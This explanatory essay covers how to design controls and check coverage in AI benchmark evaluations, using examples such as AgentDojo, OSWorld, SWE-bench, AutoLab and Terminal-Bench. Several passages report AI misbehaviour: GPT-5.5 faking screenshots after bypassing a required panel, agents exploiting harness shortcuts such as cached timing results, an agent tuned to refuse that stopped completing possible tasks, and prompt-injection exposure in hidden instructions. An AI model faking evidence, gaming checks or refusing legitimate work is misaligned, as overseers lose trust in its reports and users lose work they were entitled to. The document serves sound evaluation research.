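| Chart | Umbrella sales: 340 in April, 410 in May | The same chart |
| Text | The shop sold 220 raincoats in April and 310 in May. | The shop sold 340 umbrellas in April and 410 in May. |
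| Question | How many more umbrellas did the shop sell in May than in April? | The same question |
| Correct answer | 70 | 70 |

A system has to read the chart to answer the chart version, but can answer the text version from the sentence. Both versions require the same subtraction and the same form of answer. The system cannot remember the figures, because they are invented. It is also unlikely to guess correctly, because it has to write out a number. The raincoat figures keep the two texts similar. They also make one mistake easy to recognise, because a system that answers 90 in the chart version has used the text instead of the chart.

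Before using the pair, the evaluator can run the other controls to check that a null agent fails both versions, a reference solution passes both, and a solver that cannot see images passes only the text version.

If an AI system passes only the text version, it probably has trouble with the chart, because it has shown that it can understand the question, subtract and give an acceptable answer. If it fails both versions, it could lack any of those three abilities, and the evaluator learns nothing about whether it can read charts. A system that can read charts should pass both. If a system often passes only the chart version, the evaluator should look for a flaw in the pairs.

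One pair of text and chart versions is weak evidence, so an evaluator would make many pairs, with different numbers and wording. If a system passed 45 of 50 text versions but only 15 of 50 chart versions, poor arithmetic could not easily explain the gap. The chart versions could also serve as *anchor tasks*, which evaluators keep unchanged between rounds of testing to gauge coverage.

It is hard to change only one thing between versions. In the umbrella example, the raincoat figures might distract a system that reads charts well, while the text version has no such distraction. The evaluator could remove the raincoat sentence, but then the versions would differ in length and in how many numbers they contain. A third version could give both the raincoat and the umbrella figures in text. If the system passes that version, the raincoat figures probably do not explain a failure on the chart version.

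In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to recognising that a task is impossible and stopping, an ability that an evaluator cannot easily switch off. They changed a requirement or condition in ordinary tasks so that an agent could no longer complete them. In one, the agent has to recover eleven records, although only five ever existed. The agent should refuse that task but complete a similar one in which all the records can be recovered.

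If every task is impossible, an agent can get full marks by refusing everything. The researchers ran an automated search for better instructions and supporting software for GPT-5.5, and rewarded only correct refusals. On new customer-service tasks, the resulting agent correctly refused 8 of 32 impossible requests, the same as before, but completed only 9 of 32 possible requests, down from 19. A test of only impossible requests would not have shown this drop. When a separate search rewarded both refusals and completions, the agent correctly refused 10 impossible requests and completed 19 possible ones. Each task had only one run, so the difference between 8 and 10 could easily be chance.

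The same researchers tested whether the software around the agent could earn the credit by itself. They had the software write the refusals instead of the agent, and a simple scoring rule counted 53 of 64 impossible tasks as successes. An evaluator who runs a null agent should therefore run it inside the same software as the real agent.

Evaluators should report the two halves of a matched set separately. For example, in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models that judge whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Some edits changed only the claim's style, which should not affect the verdict. Others changed how much the claim covers or how strongly it commits, which should affect it. The judges were set to keep at least 90% of their verdicts under style edits. They kept 94.5%, but changed only 31.9% of their verdicts when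 the meaning changed. Averaging the two scores could hide a judge's failure to assess the claim. A judge that always gave the same verdict would score 100% on the style edits and 0% on the meaning edits, and one that changed its verdict after every edit would score the reverse, so both would average 50%.

The term *control task* has an older use in research on what language models represent internally. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of a word, such as its part of speech, from a model's representation of the word. An accurate probe may mean that the representation contains this information, but the probe may also have learned the answers during its own training. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang addressed this by giving each distinct word a random label and training the same kind of probe to predict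 the labels. The representations cannot contain these random labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which label goes with which word.

Hewitt and Liang defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Suppose one probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels, while another scores 95% and 70%. The first probe is more accurate, but its selectivity is only 5 points and the second's is 25, so the second is better evidence that the representation contains parts of speech. Selectivity is like the difference in score between a normal run and a removal condition, except that the researcher changes the task instead of the system's input.

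### Controls for failures

A clinical trial has *assay sensitivity* if it could have detected a difference between two treatments when there was one. The idea is central to ICH's *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000), a guideline written for drug regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States. Suppose patients do equally well on a new drug and an established one. Both drugs may have worked, or neither may have, perhaps because the patients would have recovered anyway. Adding a placebo group can show which is true. If the established drug does better than the placebo, the trial was able to detect an effective drug.

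When two models both pass 5% of the tasks in a capability evaluation, the evaluator can conclude that neither has much of the capability only if a solver known to have it would have scored higher in the same setup. If a skilled person with the same instructions, tools and time also passes only 5%, the test could not have detected the capability.

A reference solution can only partly replace that person, because its author already knew the answer. It shows that the checker accepts at least one correct answer, but not that a capable solver could work one out from the instructions in the time available.

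Animal researchers have had similar difficulties with the A-not-B test of self-control. An animal repeatedly finds food in one place, then watches a person move the food to another. To pass, it must resist going back to the first place. MacLean and colleagues used this test in a study of 36 species, and many non-primate species did badly. They may have lacked self-control, but they may also have had trouble following the person's movements.

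Researchers tested the second explanation on New Caledonian crows. They trained some crows to track food as a person moved it, and others on an unrelated choice task that involved self-control. The crows that learned to track food were more likely to pass the A-not-B test afterwards. Practice at tracking should not give a crow more self-control, so poor tracking probably caused some of the earlier failures. The result is weaker evidence about the other species, which may have failed for different reasons.

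These doubts also affect conclusions about brain size. MacLean and colleagues found that the species with the largest brains did best, but *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* reports that a later study of more birds suggested absolute brain size may not be the best predictor of performance across distantly related species. The question in the paper's title, whether the parrots or the task is at fault, raises a similar doubt about another test, the cylinder task.

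An evaluator can copy the crow experiment by helping an AI system with a demand that is not part of the capability under test. If a system fails a planning test because it formats its answers incorrectly, a worked example of the format should raise its score. The example must not contain a plan that the system could reuse, or it would also help with planning.

The Terminal-Bench audit shows how often failures can have other causes. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues examined 639 tasks and found 125 that no agent had passed without instructions to cheat. They applied checks in a fixed order and sorted each task by the first check that settled its status.

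| Status of the task | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The reference solution failed | 14 |
| Technical faults caused at least half of the agents' failures | 8 |
| The only known way to pass was to get around the checker | 4 |
| There was too little evidence that anyone could solve it | 21 |
| The reference solution passed and no such problem was found | 78 |

For 47 of the 125 tasks (38%), the score of zero was not good evidence that agents lacked an ability. In one of these, all 18 attempts ended in a technical fault before the agent did any substantial work. A leaderboard would show the same 0% for one of the other 78 tasks, which agents failed 33 times, typically after long attempts, although the reference solution passed.

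Even the 78 remaining tasks may not measure what their authors intended. An agent may have spent most of its effort installing software and never reached the difficult part. Fifty-three of the tasks have only one recorded run of the reference solution, so an unreliable environment could have gone unnoticed. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues therefore describe the 78 tasks only as candidates for genuine difficulty.

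Pass rates alone would not have identified the defective tasks. Among tasks the benchmark's reviewers rejected, the average pass rate was 17% for those with unclear instructions and 18% for those with broken or unreliable environments. It was 10% for tasks that were too hard or whose checkers accepted too narrow a range of solutions. A language model assigned the reasons for rejection based on the review discussions, so the categories are approximate.

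### How much a pass or a failure reveals

Negative controls help estimate how often a solver without the capability would pass a task, and positive controls help estimate how often a solver with it would pass. The *likelihood ratio* combines the two:

Likelihood ratio of a pass = P(pass given the capability) / P(pass without it)

By Bayes' theorem, the evaluator multiplies the odds that the system has the capability by this ratio after seeing a pass. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. After a failure, the evaluator uses the corresponding ratio for failures:

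Likelihood ratio of a failure = P(fail given the capability) / P(fail without it)

A failure is strong evidence against the capability when this ratio is close to zero. The calculation is simplified because it treats a capability as either present or absent, while many systems have part of a capability.

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, illustrate the ratio with software that reconstructs what a person saw from recordings of brain activity. An image generator can produce a realistic picture even if the recording contributes almost nothing. They suppose that judges would find a genuine reconstruction realistic 95% of the time and a spurious one 90% of the time, so realism is almost no evidence that a reconstruction is genuine. A better test is whether the reconstruction identifies the picture the person saw among 100 candidates, which they suppose a genuine reconstruction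 would do 90% of the time and a spurious one 1% of the time. The table adds a very hard test for comparison.

| Illustration | Pass rate with the capability | Pass rate without it | Ratio after a pass | Ratio after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 0.50 |
| Choosing among 100 pictures | 90% | 1% | 90 | 0.10 |
| A very hard test | 10% | 0.1% | 100 | 0.90 |

Suppose an evaluator starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a system has the capability. If the system passes the realism test, this estimate rises only to 21%, while a pass on the 100-picture test raises it to 96%. A pass on the very hard test is slightly stronger evidence than a pass on the 100-picture test, but a failure barely lowers the estimate, because capable systems also fail most of the time. If the task is broken and everyone fails, a failure doesn't change the estimate at all.

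An evaluator has to estimate both pass rates from a limited number of runs. If a negative control never passes in 20 runs, its true pass rate may still be above zero, and the evaluator can only put an upper limit on it.

The negative control should also go through the whole procedure that produces the reported score. Kamitani and Shirakawa call a control shallow if it leaves out steps such as choosing the best of several results. In their example, a system without the capability looks successful in 2% of single analyses and a system with it in 90%, a ratio of 45. If researchers run 20 independent analyses and report the best one, the chance of a false success rises to 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. The ratio then falls to 2.7 if the capable system's success rate stays at 90%, and to 3 if it always succeeds. An evaluator who reports a model's best result from 20 prompts should therefore give the negative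 control the same 20 prompts.

Several passes may be little better evidence than one if the same shortcut solves every task. When the tasks are independent, the evaluator can multiply their likelihood ratios, so ten passes with a ratio of 3 each would give a combined ratio of about 59,000. But suppose one shortcut solves all ten tasks, and a system without the capability has a one-in-three chance of using it. If a capable system always passes, the combined ratio is still only 3. A control family should therefore vary its wording, layout and sources so that one shortcut cannot solve every task.

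Kamitani and Shirakawa describe three pitfalls of negative controls. A clean control is sometimes impossible to build because the features people use to judge success are themselves effects of the capability. For example, if graders test understanding by how clearly a system explains an argument, it is hard to build a solver that explains it just as clearly without understanding it. The evaluator then has to use several imperfect controls and treat the pass rate of solvers without the capability as uncertain.

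A badly designed control can also introduce shortcuts. In the picture test, if the wrong candidates differ from the right one in brightness or subject, a reconstruction with no fine detail could succeed by matching those features. Choosing wrong candidates with the same kind of subject and similar brightness makes this harder. The scoring method can also introduce a shortcut if it uses the same measurements as the system it scores. In one reanalysis, researchers compared reconstructions with pictures using the same image features that had guided the reconstruction. The reconstructions matched the right picture about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In an independent comparison of pixels, the result was close to chance.

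The pass rate without the capability depends on which tasks the evaluator uses, such as familiar or entirely new ones, and on which solver stands in for a system without the capability. The last pitfall is to treat this rate as a fixed property of the test. On chest X-ray questions, for example, a null agent should score zero, an ordinary text-only model might score somewhat above chance, and the text-only model that Asadi and colleagues trained on such questions beat the radiologists.

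## Checking whether a run called on the capability

Controls can show that a task requires a capability, but an agent may still end a run without reaching the part that requires it. For example, it may give up early or never open the file that contains the difficulty. The evaluator has to check for this in the record of the run, which usually includes the messages the agent received, the tools it called and the results they returned. *Exposure* is evidence from this record that the agent encountered the situation the task was meant to test.

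### Five events in a run

Suppose an evaluator tests whether an agent can read charts by asking it to report how many umbrellas a shop sold in May. The answer is in a chart in a PDF. Five separate things could be true of the run.

| Illustration | Best evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The situation existed: the file contained the chart | A saved copy of the file | Whether the agent opened it |
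| The system saw it: the chart reached the model | The messages sent to the model | Whether the model took any notice of it |
| The system used the capability: it read the chart | The model enlarged the chart and quoted its figures | Whether it could have passed another way |
| The system needed the capability | It fails when the evaluator reruns the task without the chart | Whether another system would need it too |
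| The system passed | The checker's verdict | Whether the checker is right |

The score depends only on the last event, which can happen without the other four. For example, if a footnote in the PDF also gives the May figure, the agent can pass without looking at the chart. A run record is good evidence of the first two events and weaker evidence of the third. By itself, it can't establish the fourth, that the system needed the capability, because that depends on what would have happened without the capability.

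If the agent fails but the chart never reached the model, the evaluator should record the result as undetermined instead of a failure.

### Exposure in a prompt-injection benchmark

Shahriyar and colleagues measured how often the hidden instruction in prompt-injection tests reached the model. The tests came from part of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks such as banking and sending Slack messages. They ran four small open models, each with two prompts, on nine hostile versions of 36 ordinary tasks.

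Only 1,089 of the 2,592 hostile runs (42%) were exposed. The other 1,503 reveal nothing about how the models respond after reading the text.

Exposure was probably low partly because the agents were not very good at the ordinary tasks. Even without hostile text, the eight combinations of model and prompt completed between 0 and 7 of the 12 office tasks, and between 1 and 11 of the 12 Slack tasks. An agent that fails early may never retrieve the message containing the attack. More capable agents might reach it more often, so 42% is not a general figure for AgentDojo.

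### Checking the test before scoring the agent

Some tests depend on an event happening at the right moment. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) studies how agents cope when information changes while they are working. In one task, an agent uses email, a calendar and a booking portal to arrange a suitable clinic appointment. The portal shows the agent a session's location. When the agent later begins to book, the test software changes the location in the clinic's records without notifying the agent. The agent can still find the new location by returning to the original page.

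The change must come after the agent has seen the old location. If it came earlier, the agent would have the correct information from the start and nothing out of date to notice. Kadu and colleagues therefore judge each run in two stages:

1. They check that the portal showed the old location, that the change then happened exactly once, and that the model received all the information it was supposed to get.
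2. If the run is valid, they check whether the agent made the right booking, using the clinic's records instead of the agent's own report.

This order prevents a fault in the test from counting as a failure by the model. If an outage stops a page from reaching the model, the run is invalid, and the researchers can replace it within limits they set in advance. If the model receives everything but runs out of its 48 permitted actions, it has failed. The researchers also distinguish between the portal sending a page, the model receiving it and the model understanding it, and they can confirm only the first two from their logs.

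Claude Opus 5 attempted 16 versions of the clinic task under three conditions, and the location changed in all of them.

| Information on the final screen | Successful bookings |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the location | 0 of 16 |
| A reminder to check, with a link to the original page | 2 of 16 |
| The same reminder and link, plus the new location | 15 of 16 |

The researchers had confirmed that the change took place, so a faulty trigger can't explain the 16 failures in the first condition. The 15 successes in the last condition show that the model could complete the booking when it had the right location. It probably failed in the other conditions because it did not check the location again, although seeing the new location on the final screen also saved it some actions. In the first condition, nothing had alerted the model to the change, so its failures there don't show that it ignored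 a change it knew about.

A valid run may not require the capability. In Kadu and colleagues' second task, an agent approves an insurance claim after the policy's payment limit has changed. The correct payment is the claim minus the deductible, capped at the current limit. Suppose the claim is $500, the deductible is $100, and the limit falls from $1,000 to $600. An agent that still believes the limit is $1,000 will correctly approve $400, so it can pass without noticing the change. If the limit had fallen to $300, the same agent would have overpaid by $100 and failed.

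To guard against tasks that don't require the capability, the researchers first ran a reference solution on every generated task, along with scripts written without the behaviour under test.

The two tasks also differ in how they handle runs in which the change never happened. The researchers replace such runs in the clinic task but count them as failures in the insurance task. They fixed both rules in advance, and either can be reasonable. But the clinic success rate describes only runs in which the location changed, while the insurance rate also depends on how often agents reached the point that triggers the change.

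Checks on run records can miss problems. Kadu and colleagues tested their checks on deliberately corrupted records. The checks caught all 26 records in one set, but only 25 of 39 in another set, which was produced by an external generator. Simpler log checks caught four of those 39.

### Using a tool and needing it

Tool calls are easier to observe than understanding because they appear in the record. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a benchmark for measuring whether a tool helps coding agents. One candidate task passed every check that did not involve running it, but in a trial run the agent worked for 41 turns without calling the tool under test. Jarmak removed the task from the comparison because the agent with the tool had in effect worked under the same conditions as the agent without it.

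Jarmak recommends recording three facts for every task in such a comparison:

- whether the agent that had the tool called it
- whether the agent without the tool could reach it some other way
- whether both agents received equivalent information about the task

The agent may ignore the tool, so recording that it was switched on is not enough. Jarmak also suggests logging the number of calls, what the agent asked for, how much the tool returned, and when the result reached the model. The evaluator should decide which tasks to exclude before seeing the results, because afterwards they could easily drop the tasks on which the tool did badly.

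If a run contains no calls to a tool, the agent did not use it. But a call does not show that the tool was useful, because the agent may have ignored the result or already known the answer. A rerun without the tool can show whether the task needed it.

Removing every task on which the agent made no tool calls would be a mistake if the capability under test includes deciding when to use a tool. An agent that answered from faulty memory when it should have searched the web has failed at that decision. Under the grading instructions for *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark of agents in long conversations, graders therefore first decide whether the task needed any tools. An agent that makes no calls gets full marks if it needed none and zero if it needed some. Graders also judge each call by whether it was sensible when the agent made it, even if the result was useless.

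### Computer-use tasks that a terminal can solve

OSWorld is a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting. It checks only the final state of the computer, so an AI system can pass by looking at the screen, clicking and typing, or by running commands in a terminal with little use of the graphical interface. Many people still take the score as a measure of how well a system can use a graphical interface.

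Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the 361 tasks that most evaluations use. It estimated that about 15% need only a terminal, and that commands and short programs could replace much of the graphical work in another 30%. In one task, the agent must fill each blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. A person would do this in the spreadsheet program, but an agent can find the file and edit it with a few lines of Python. One reviewer classified every task and a second checked a random sample, so the percentages depend on the reviewers' judgement about what an agent could do.

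An experiment suggests that even more of the tasks can be done without seeing the screen. In *WeaveBench*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 on OSWorld in two setups. In one it could use commands and code but could not see the screen, and in the other it could use only screenshots, mouse and keyboard. It passed 79.1% of tasks without the screen and 77.3% with it, and took about half as many steps without it. Even in the image editor GIMP, it passed more tasks without the screen (57.7%) than with it (42.3%).

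The gap between 79% and Epoch AI's combined 45% may partly reflect differences in method. Epoch AI counted only tasks that its reviewers agreed on, and the reviewers may have missed routes that a capable agent would find. Li and colleagues also used an AI judge instead of OSWorld's own checkers, so some passes may be mistakes. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence that most OSWorld tasks do not require the graphical interface when a terminal is available.

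Whether a task requires the graphical interface therefore depends on the setup. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports a score of 86.2 for an agent that received only screenshots and acted only through the mouse and keyboard. That agent had to use the screen, but it may not have needed much skill with each application, because an agent can open a terminal with the mouse and type commands into it. Epoch AI saw some models download software packages even though they had no coding tools. The run record would show how often this happened.

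*Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) reports that by July 2026 leading agents had passed 85% on OSWorld-Verified, the July 2025 revision of OSWorld. The original human score was about 72%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from August, marks whether each agent had access to coding actions, which makes the scores easier to interpret. Epoch AI's percentages may no longer be exact, since OSWorld's makers have kept revising the tasks.

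The same team has released a successor with 108 much longer tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes operating the graphical interface as the main thing it evaluates. An evaluator would still have to rerun the new tasks with a terminal and no view of the screen to confirm that they require using the interface.

Li and colleagues ran this kind of control on WeaveBench, their set of 114 tasks designed to require both the terminal and the graphical interface. No model passed more than 3.5% of the tasks with only the terminal, while the best model passed 35.1% with both. No model passed more than 1.8% with only the graphical interface, but this is weaker evidence that the tasks require the terminal, because the screenshots filled the models' context before they could finish.

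Run records also exposed false successes on WeaveBench. In one task, GPT-5.5 had to reorder the sections of a document using a panel in a word processor. It instead edited the file directly and faked screenshots of the panel. The judge examined the whole run and gave it zero. The finished document alone would not have shown that the model had bypassed the panel.

### When exposed runs are not comparable

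Comparing systems only on their exposed runs can be misleading. A system's own behaviour often determines which of its runs are exposed, so two systems may be compared on different mixtures of easy and hard cases.

Suppose an evaluator hides one hostile instruction in each of 100 emails. Half look like spam and half look like invoices. Systems A and B both obey 10% of the instructions they read in the spam-like emails and 50% of those they read in the invoice-like ones. System A opens fewer emails than System B and is especially likely to skip spam.

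| Illustration | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Spam-like emails opened | 10 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Instructions obeyed in them | 1 | 5 |
| Invoice-like emails opened | 30 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Instructions obeyed in them | 15 | 25 |
| Attack success, all runs | 16 of 100 (16%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Attack success, exposed runs | 16 of 40 (40%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

Systems A and B respond in the same way to each kind of email, although A looks safer across all runs and more vulnerable across exposed runs. A's exposed rate is higher because three quarters of the attacks it read were of the more effective kind, compared with half of those B read.

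A similar problem affects tests of whether agents notice faulty tools. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave two models 31 maths problems and replaced one tool result with a plausible wrong one. They planned 248 such runs across four versions of the agent, but in 27 the model never called the tool, so it never saw the false result. Their counts imply that this happened in 8 of 124 runs for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 19 of 124 for the stronger Claude Sonnet 5. If Sonnet tended to skip the tool on easier problems, the runs in which it did see the false result would have involved harder problems on average.

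The same bias can affect how useful a tool appears. In two versions of the agent, the model could request a separate check of a suspicious result. The models used this check in only 26 of 109 graded runs with a false result, and gave the right final answer in 25 of those 26. The researchers warn that the models may have requested a check mainly when the error was easy to spot. The check might therefore do less well if the agent had to use it every time.

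The evaluator can make the comparison fairer by reporting results separately for each type of task, which in the email example would show that the two systems behave alike. The evaluator can also compare systems only on tasks where both were exposed. On the 40 emails that A opened, B would also be expected to obey 16 instructions. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi made this kind of comparison between versions of the same model. But it leaves out every task on which either system was unexposed, and the remaining tasks may be unusual.

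The evaluator can also ensure that every model receives the text under test. In a separate experiment, Shahriyar and colleagues did this by having the test software retrieve the first record for the agent. This makes the responses easier to compare, but it no longer tests whether an agent would open the record by itself.

When exposure varies, evaluators should publish both the all-runs rate and the exposed-runs rate, along with the number of runs behind each. In the email example, the all-runs rate answers a practical question about how often the system obeys a hostile instruction while handling this set of emails. The exposed-runs rate describes how often it obeys one after opening the email. An attack that the system never reads cannot succeed, so the two are connected by a simple formula:

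All-runs rate = share of runs exposed × exposed-runs rate

System A's all-runs rate is 40% × 40% = 16%. If a new version of A opened every email but responded to each kind of email as before, its all-runs rate would rise from 16% to 30%, while its exposed-runs rate would fall from 40% to 30%. A reader who saw only one of these rates could easily conclude that the system had become better or worse at resisting attacks, when it had only started opening more emails.

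## How coverage shrinks unnoticed and how controls reveal it

Coverage can fall between two rounds of testing even if nobody edits or deletes a task. A newer model may have learned the answers, the test software may contain a shortcut, the environment may decay, runs may crash, or a safeguard may route the task to a different model. Some of these changes raise the score and others lower it.

### Learned answers and unintended routes

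SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 software problems that programmers reported and fixed in public Python projects. For each problem, the model gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and hidden tests check whether its repair works. Because the projects are public, developers may train a model on the original fixes, and the model can then pass from memory.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit that checked whether models had already learned the answers to tasks. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task over 15 turns, trying different prompts, while another model rated how much task-specific information they revealed. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. Gemini did this for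 one task when the prompt contained only the task's ID. That prompt was much like a removal condition because it left out both the problem description and the code.

Information learned in training can also raise a model's score. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the problem description did not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that the project had added this parameter in about version 4.1. A skilled programmer working only from the description would probably have failed, so a pass on this task is better evidence of memory than of skill.

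OpenAI does not say how many of the 500 tasks each model had learned, so the audit gives no figure for coverage. A model that can recall a fix under persistent questioning may also be able to work it out without recalling it. GPT-5 could see the fixes and could have given hints, although OpenAI used a second judge to check the strongest cases for hints.

The audit's best-known figure concerns flawed tasks, a separate problem. OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve and found that at least 59.4% had seriously flawed tests or descriptions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If all 82 were impossible without inside knowledge, a model that had not learned the answers could score at most 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which would leave little room for improvements in skill.

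OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, on which the same kind of questioning had turned up fewer and milder cases. Pass rates on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. This increase could come from better programming, learned answers or both. OpenAI has since audited SWE-bench Pro too.

A model can also pass a task without doing the intended work. In each of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, an agent must write an input that triggers a reported security flaw, but the checker accepts any input that crashes the vulnerable version of a program and not the fixed version. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) examined 1,286 passes by the model GLM-5.3. They judged that 89 of the inputs had triggered a different flaw, and they had too little evidence to classify another ten. Counting only the inputs judged to have triggered the intended flaw lowers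 the pass rate from 85.3% to 78.8%. The 89 inputs still show some skill at finding flaws, but not at reproducing the reported one. A language model made many of these judgements, and Ding and Wu say that they need independent validation.

### Shortcuts waiting in the test software

AutoLab is a benchmark of 36 research and engineering tasks for agents. Shao and colleagues, who reported the case of the published sorting network, audited all 36 and found a shortcut in 24.

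| Source of the shortcut | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A public answer | 4 | The published sorting network |
| Information that should have been hidden | 8 | The answers to a test of a game-playing model were in the agent's workspace |
| Predictable test data | 1 | The fixed structure of a document collection gave away how to search it |
| The scoring procedure | 11 | The harness timed a sorting program five times on the same numbers, so the program could store its result |
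| None found | 12 | |

Agents don't always use an available shortcut. In the timed sorting task, the agent wrote a real sorting program. In another task, which required matching records from two tables, the agent ignored a file containing the expected result and did the matching itself. Both tasks tested this agent's skill as intended, but they may not test the next agent's, because it may use the shortcuts.

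A test the researchers built on another benchmark shows how easily this can happen. The harness, the software that runs and scores the agent's work, used the same inputs for a warm-up and the timed run. An agent's program stored its results during the warm-up and looked them up during the timed run in about 0.009 milliseconds. Storing results is common in programming, so a reviewer who read only the code might have seen nothing wrong.

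The AutoLab audit covered a single version of each task, so it shows how many tasks could stop requiring the intended ability, not how many have. A change to the harness can open a new shortcut, for example by copying an answer file into the agent's workspace or turning on internet access. In GameLogicBench, internet access let agents find the original source code. A more capable agent may also find a shortcut that was always there. Shao and colleagues recommend a new audit after any change to the tasks, agents, harness or scoring.

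### Environments that decay

The best long-term evidence on coverage decay comes from ordinary software testing. Fuzzing finds faults by running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, which a small piece of code called a fuzz harness feeds to the program. If developers change the program but not the harness, the inputs may no longer reach some of the program's code.

In *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation*, Görz, Schilling and colleagues (2026) studied 342 projects on Google's OSS-Fuzz platform with data from 2016 to 2024. They measured code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the inputs reach. Average coverage declined only slightly over several years, so most harnesses aged well. But about 5% of fuzz targets, the individual entry points into a program, lost more than five percentage points within six months of their last update, and this share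 grew over longer periods.

Coverage losses can be hard to see because the fuzzer keeps running. A 2024 security review of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, found that its developers had drastically reduced their fuzzing coverage by accident without noticing. In the projects that Görz and colleagues examined by hand, the most common cause was new development, such as an added input check that the harness could not get past. Sometimes a change to the build process left out a fuzz target.

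The platform's code coverage measure can hide that last kind of loss because it counts only the lines that at least one target can reach. If a target disappears, lines that only it could reach may drop out of the total too, and the percentage may barely change.

AI evaluations that rely on websites, outside services or software packages can decay in similar ways. If a package disappears and the task becomes impossible, a reference solution will fail and reveal the problem. But if the only thing to disappear is the misleading web page that made the task hard, a reference solution may still pass, and the evaluator has to check the run records to see whether agents still encounter that page.

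### Runs that leave the denominator

When a run crashes, the evaluator has to decide whether to include it in the total used to calculate the score. Inspect, evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), leaves such runs out by default. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four tasks. The model gets one right and one wrong, the third ends in an error, and the fourth receives no score. The reported accuracy is 50%, based on the two scored tasks. If the other two had produced results, it could have been anywhere from 25% to 75%.

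Inspect records the missing tasks and, according to UK AISI's *Errors and Limits*, displays a warning when tasks have failed to run. But a reader who sees only the published percentage will not see the warning. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* describes an alternative setting that scores whatever the agent had done before the error, so the task stays in the total.

Missing runs are common in tests of agents. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) analyses why agents fail on Terminal-Bench and excludes the roughly 27% of runs that ended because of faults in the test infrastructure. If the faults occur at random, excluding these runs makes the score less precise but does not bias it. If they occur mostly on tasks that require the capability, perhaps because those tasks involve large images or long sessions, the exclusions also change what the score measures.

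Suppose a fault in the image service crashes 40 of the 80 tasks that require the capability in the earlier round of the 100-task example. The system passes 20 of the 40 that still run, and 18 of the 20 tasks that don't require the capability.

| Illustration: treatment of the 40 crashed tasks | Result |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 38 of 60, or 63% |
| Count them as failures | 38 of 100, or 38% |
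| Report them as undetermined | 38 passes, 22 failures and 40 undetermined, so the score lies between 38% and 78% |

Without the fault, the score would have been 58%. Leaving out the crashed tasks raises it by five points, although coverage has fallen from 80% to 40%.

The best remedy is to rerun crashed tasks under rules set in advance. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) reports 768 scored runs for its eight main agents and another 349 that ended without a score because of faults such as failed connections. The evaluators filled the gaps by continuing runs or starting new ones. They chose which runs to count by finish time and validity, not by score, so nobody could keep rerunning a task until the agent did well.

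Rerunning crashed attempts can also be too generous, because an agent could get another try by breaking its own environment. *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents that manage computer systems, allows a fresh attempt when setup fails before the agent starts work. But if the environment is later so damaged that the checker cannot run, the benchmark reports the attempt as "uncovered" and scores it zero.

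Publishing the number of scored runs next to the number planned is a simple way to show readers what is missing. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) does this for its additional experiments, in which 2,062 of 2,073 planned runs received scores. This ratio measures only the part of coverage that concerns valid runs.

### A release gate that passed without running its checks

Jeon describes in detail a case from ordinary software in which missing results were counted as a pass. A release gate was meant to block faulty new versions of a program that searches stored sensor readings for specified conditions. For about two weeks, the gate let every version through although some of its checks were not running.

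One part of the gate had two checks to confirm that the program stays silent when nothing is wrong, but neither ran. Another part, which looked for inconsistencies, ran six of its eight checks. The missing checks needed a database that nobody had set up in the test environment, so each ended in an error and the software marked it as unavailable.

The gate then made its decision in three steps:

1. It collected the checks that had produced a result, which left out the unavailable ones.
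2. It counted the violations among them.
3. It passed the new version if the count was zero.

The first part produced no results, so there were no violations to count and that part passed. A second rule in the gate had a similar flaw, because it blocked a release only if the combined result was "false", and the combined result was "no answer" when no checks ran. The only outward sign of trouble was the gate's 48-second run time, which was short because much of the work had not happened. This was easy to miss because a fast run looks like good news.

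Each step was reasonable by itself. The setup software turned the database error into a warning so that work could continue, and marking a check as unavailable was accurate. But nothing compared the number of checks that ran with the number that should have run.

The repair added this comparison. The gate now calculates the expected number of checks from their definitions, because a fixed number could go out of date. If an evaluation grew from 100 tasks to 120 and 20 crashed, a program that still expected 100 would find nothing missing.

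The gate also gained a third verdict besides "pass" and "violate": "unable to determine", which blocks the release. The next build failed with the same six of eight checks running that had been enough to pass before, and the gate passed again only after the missing checks were running. Eleven new tests covered the repaired decision rule, and six of them failed on the old rule because it treated an empty set of results as a pass.

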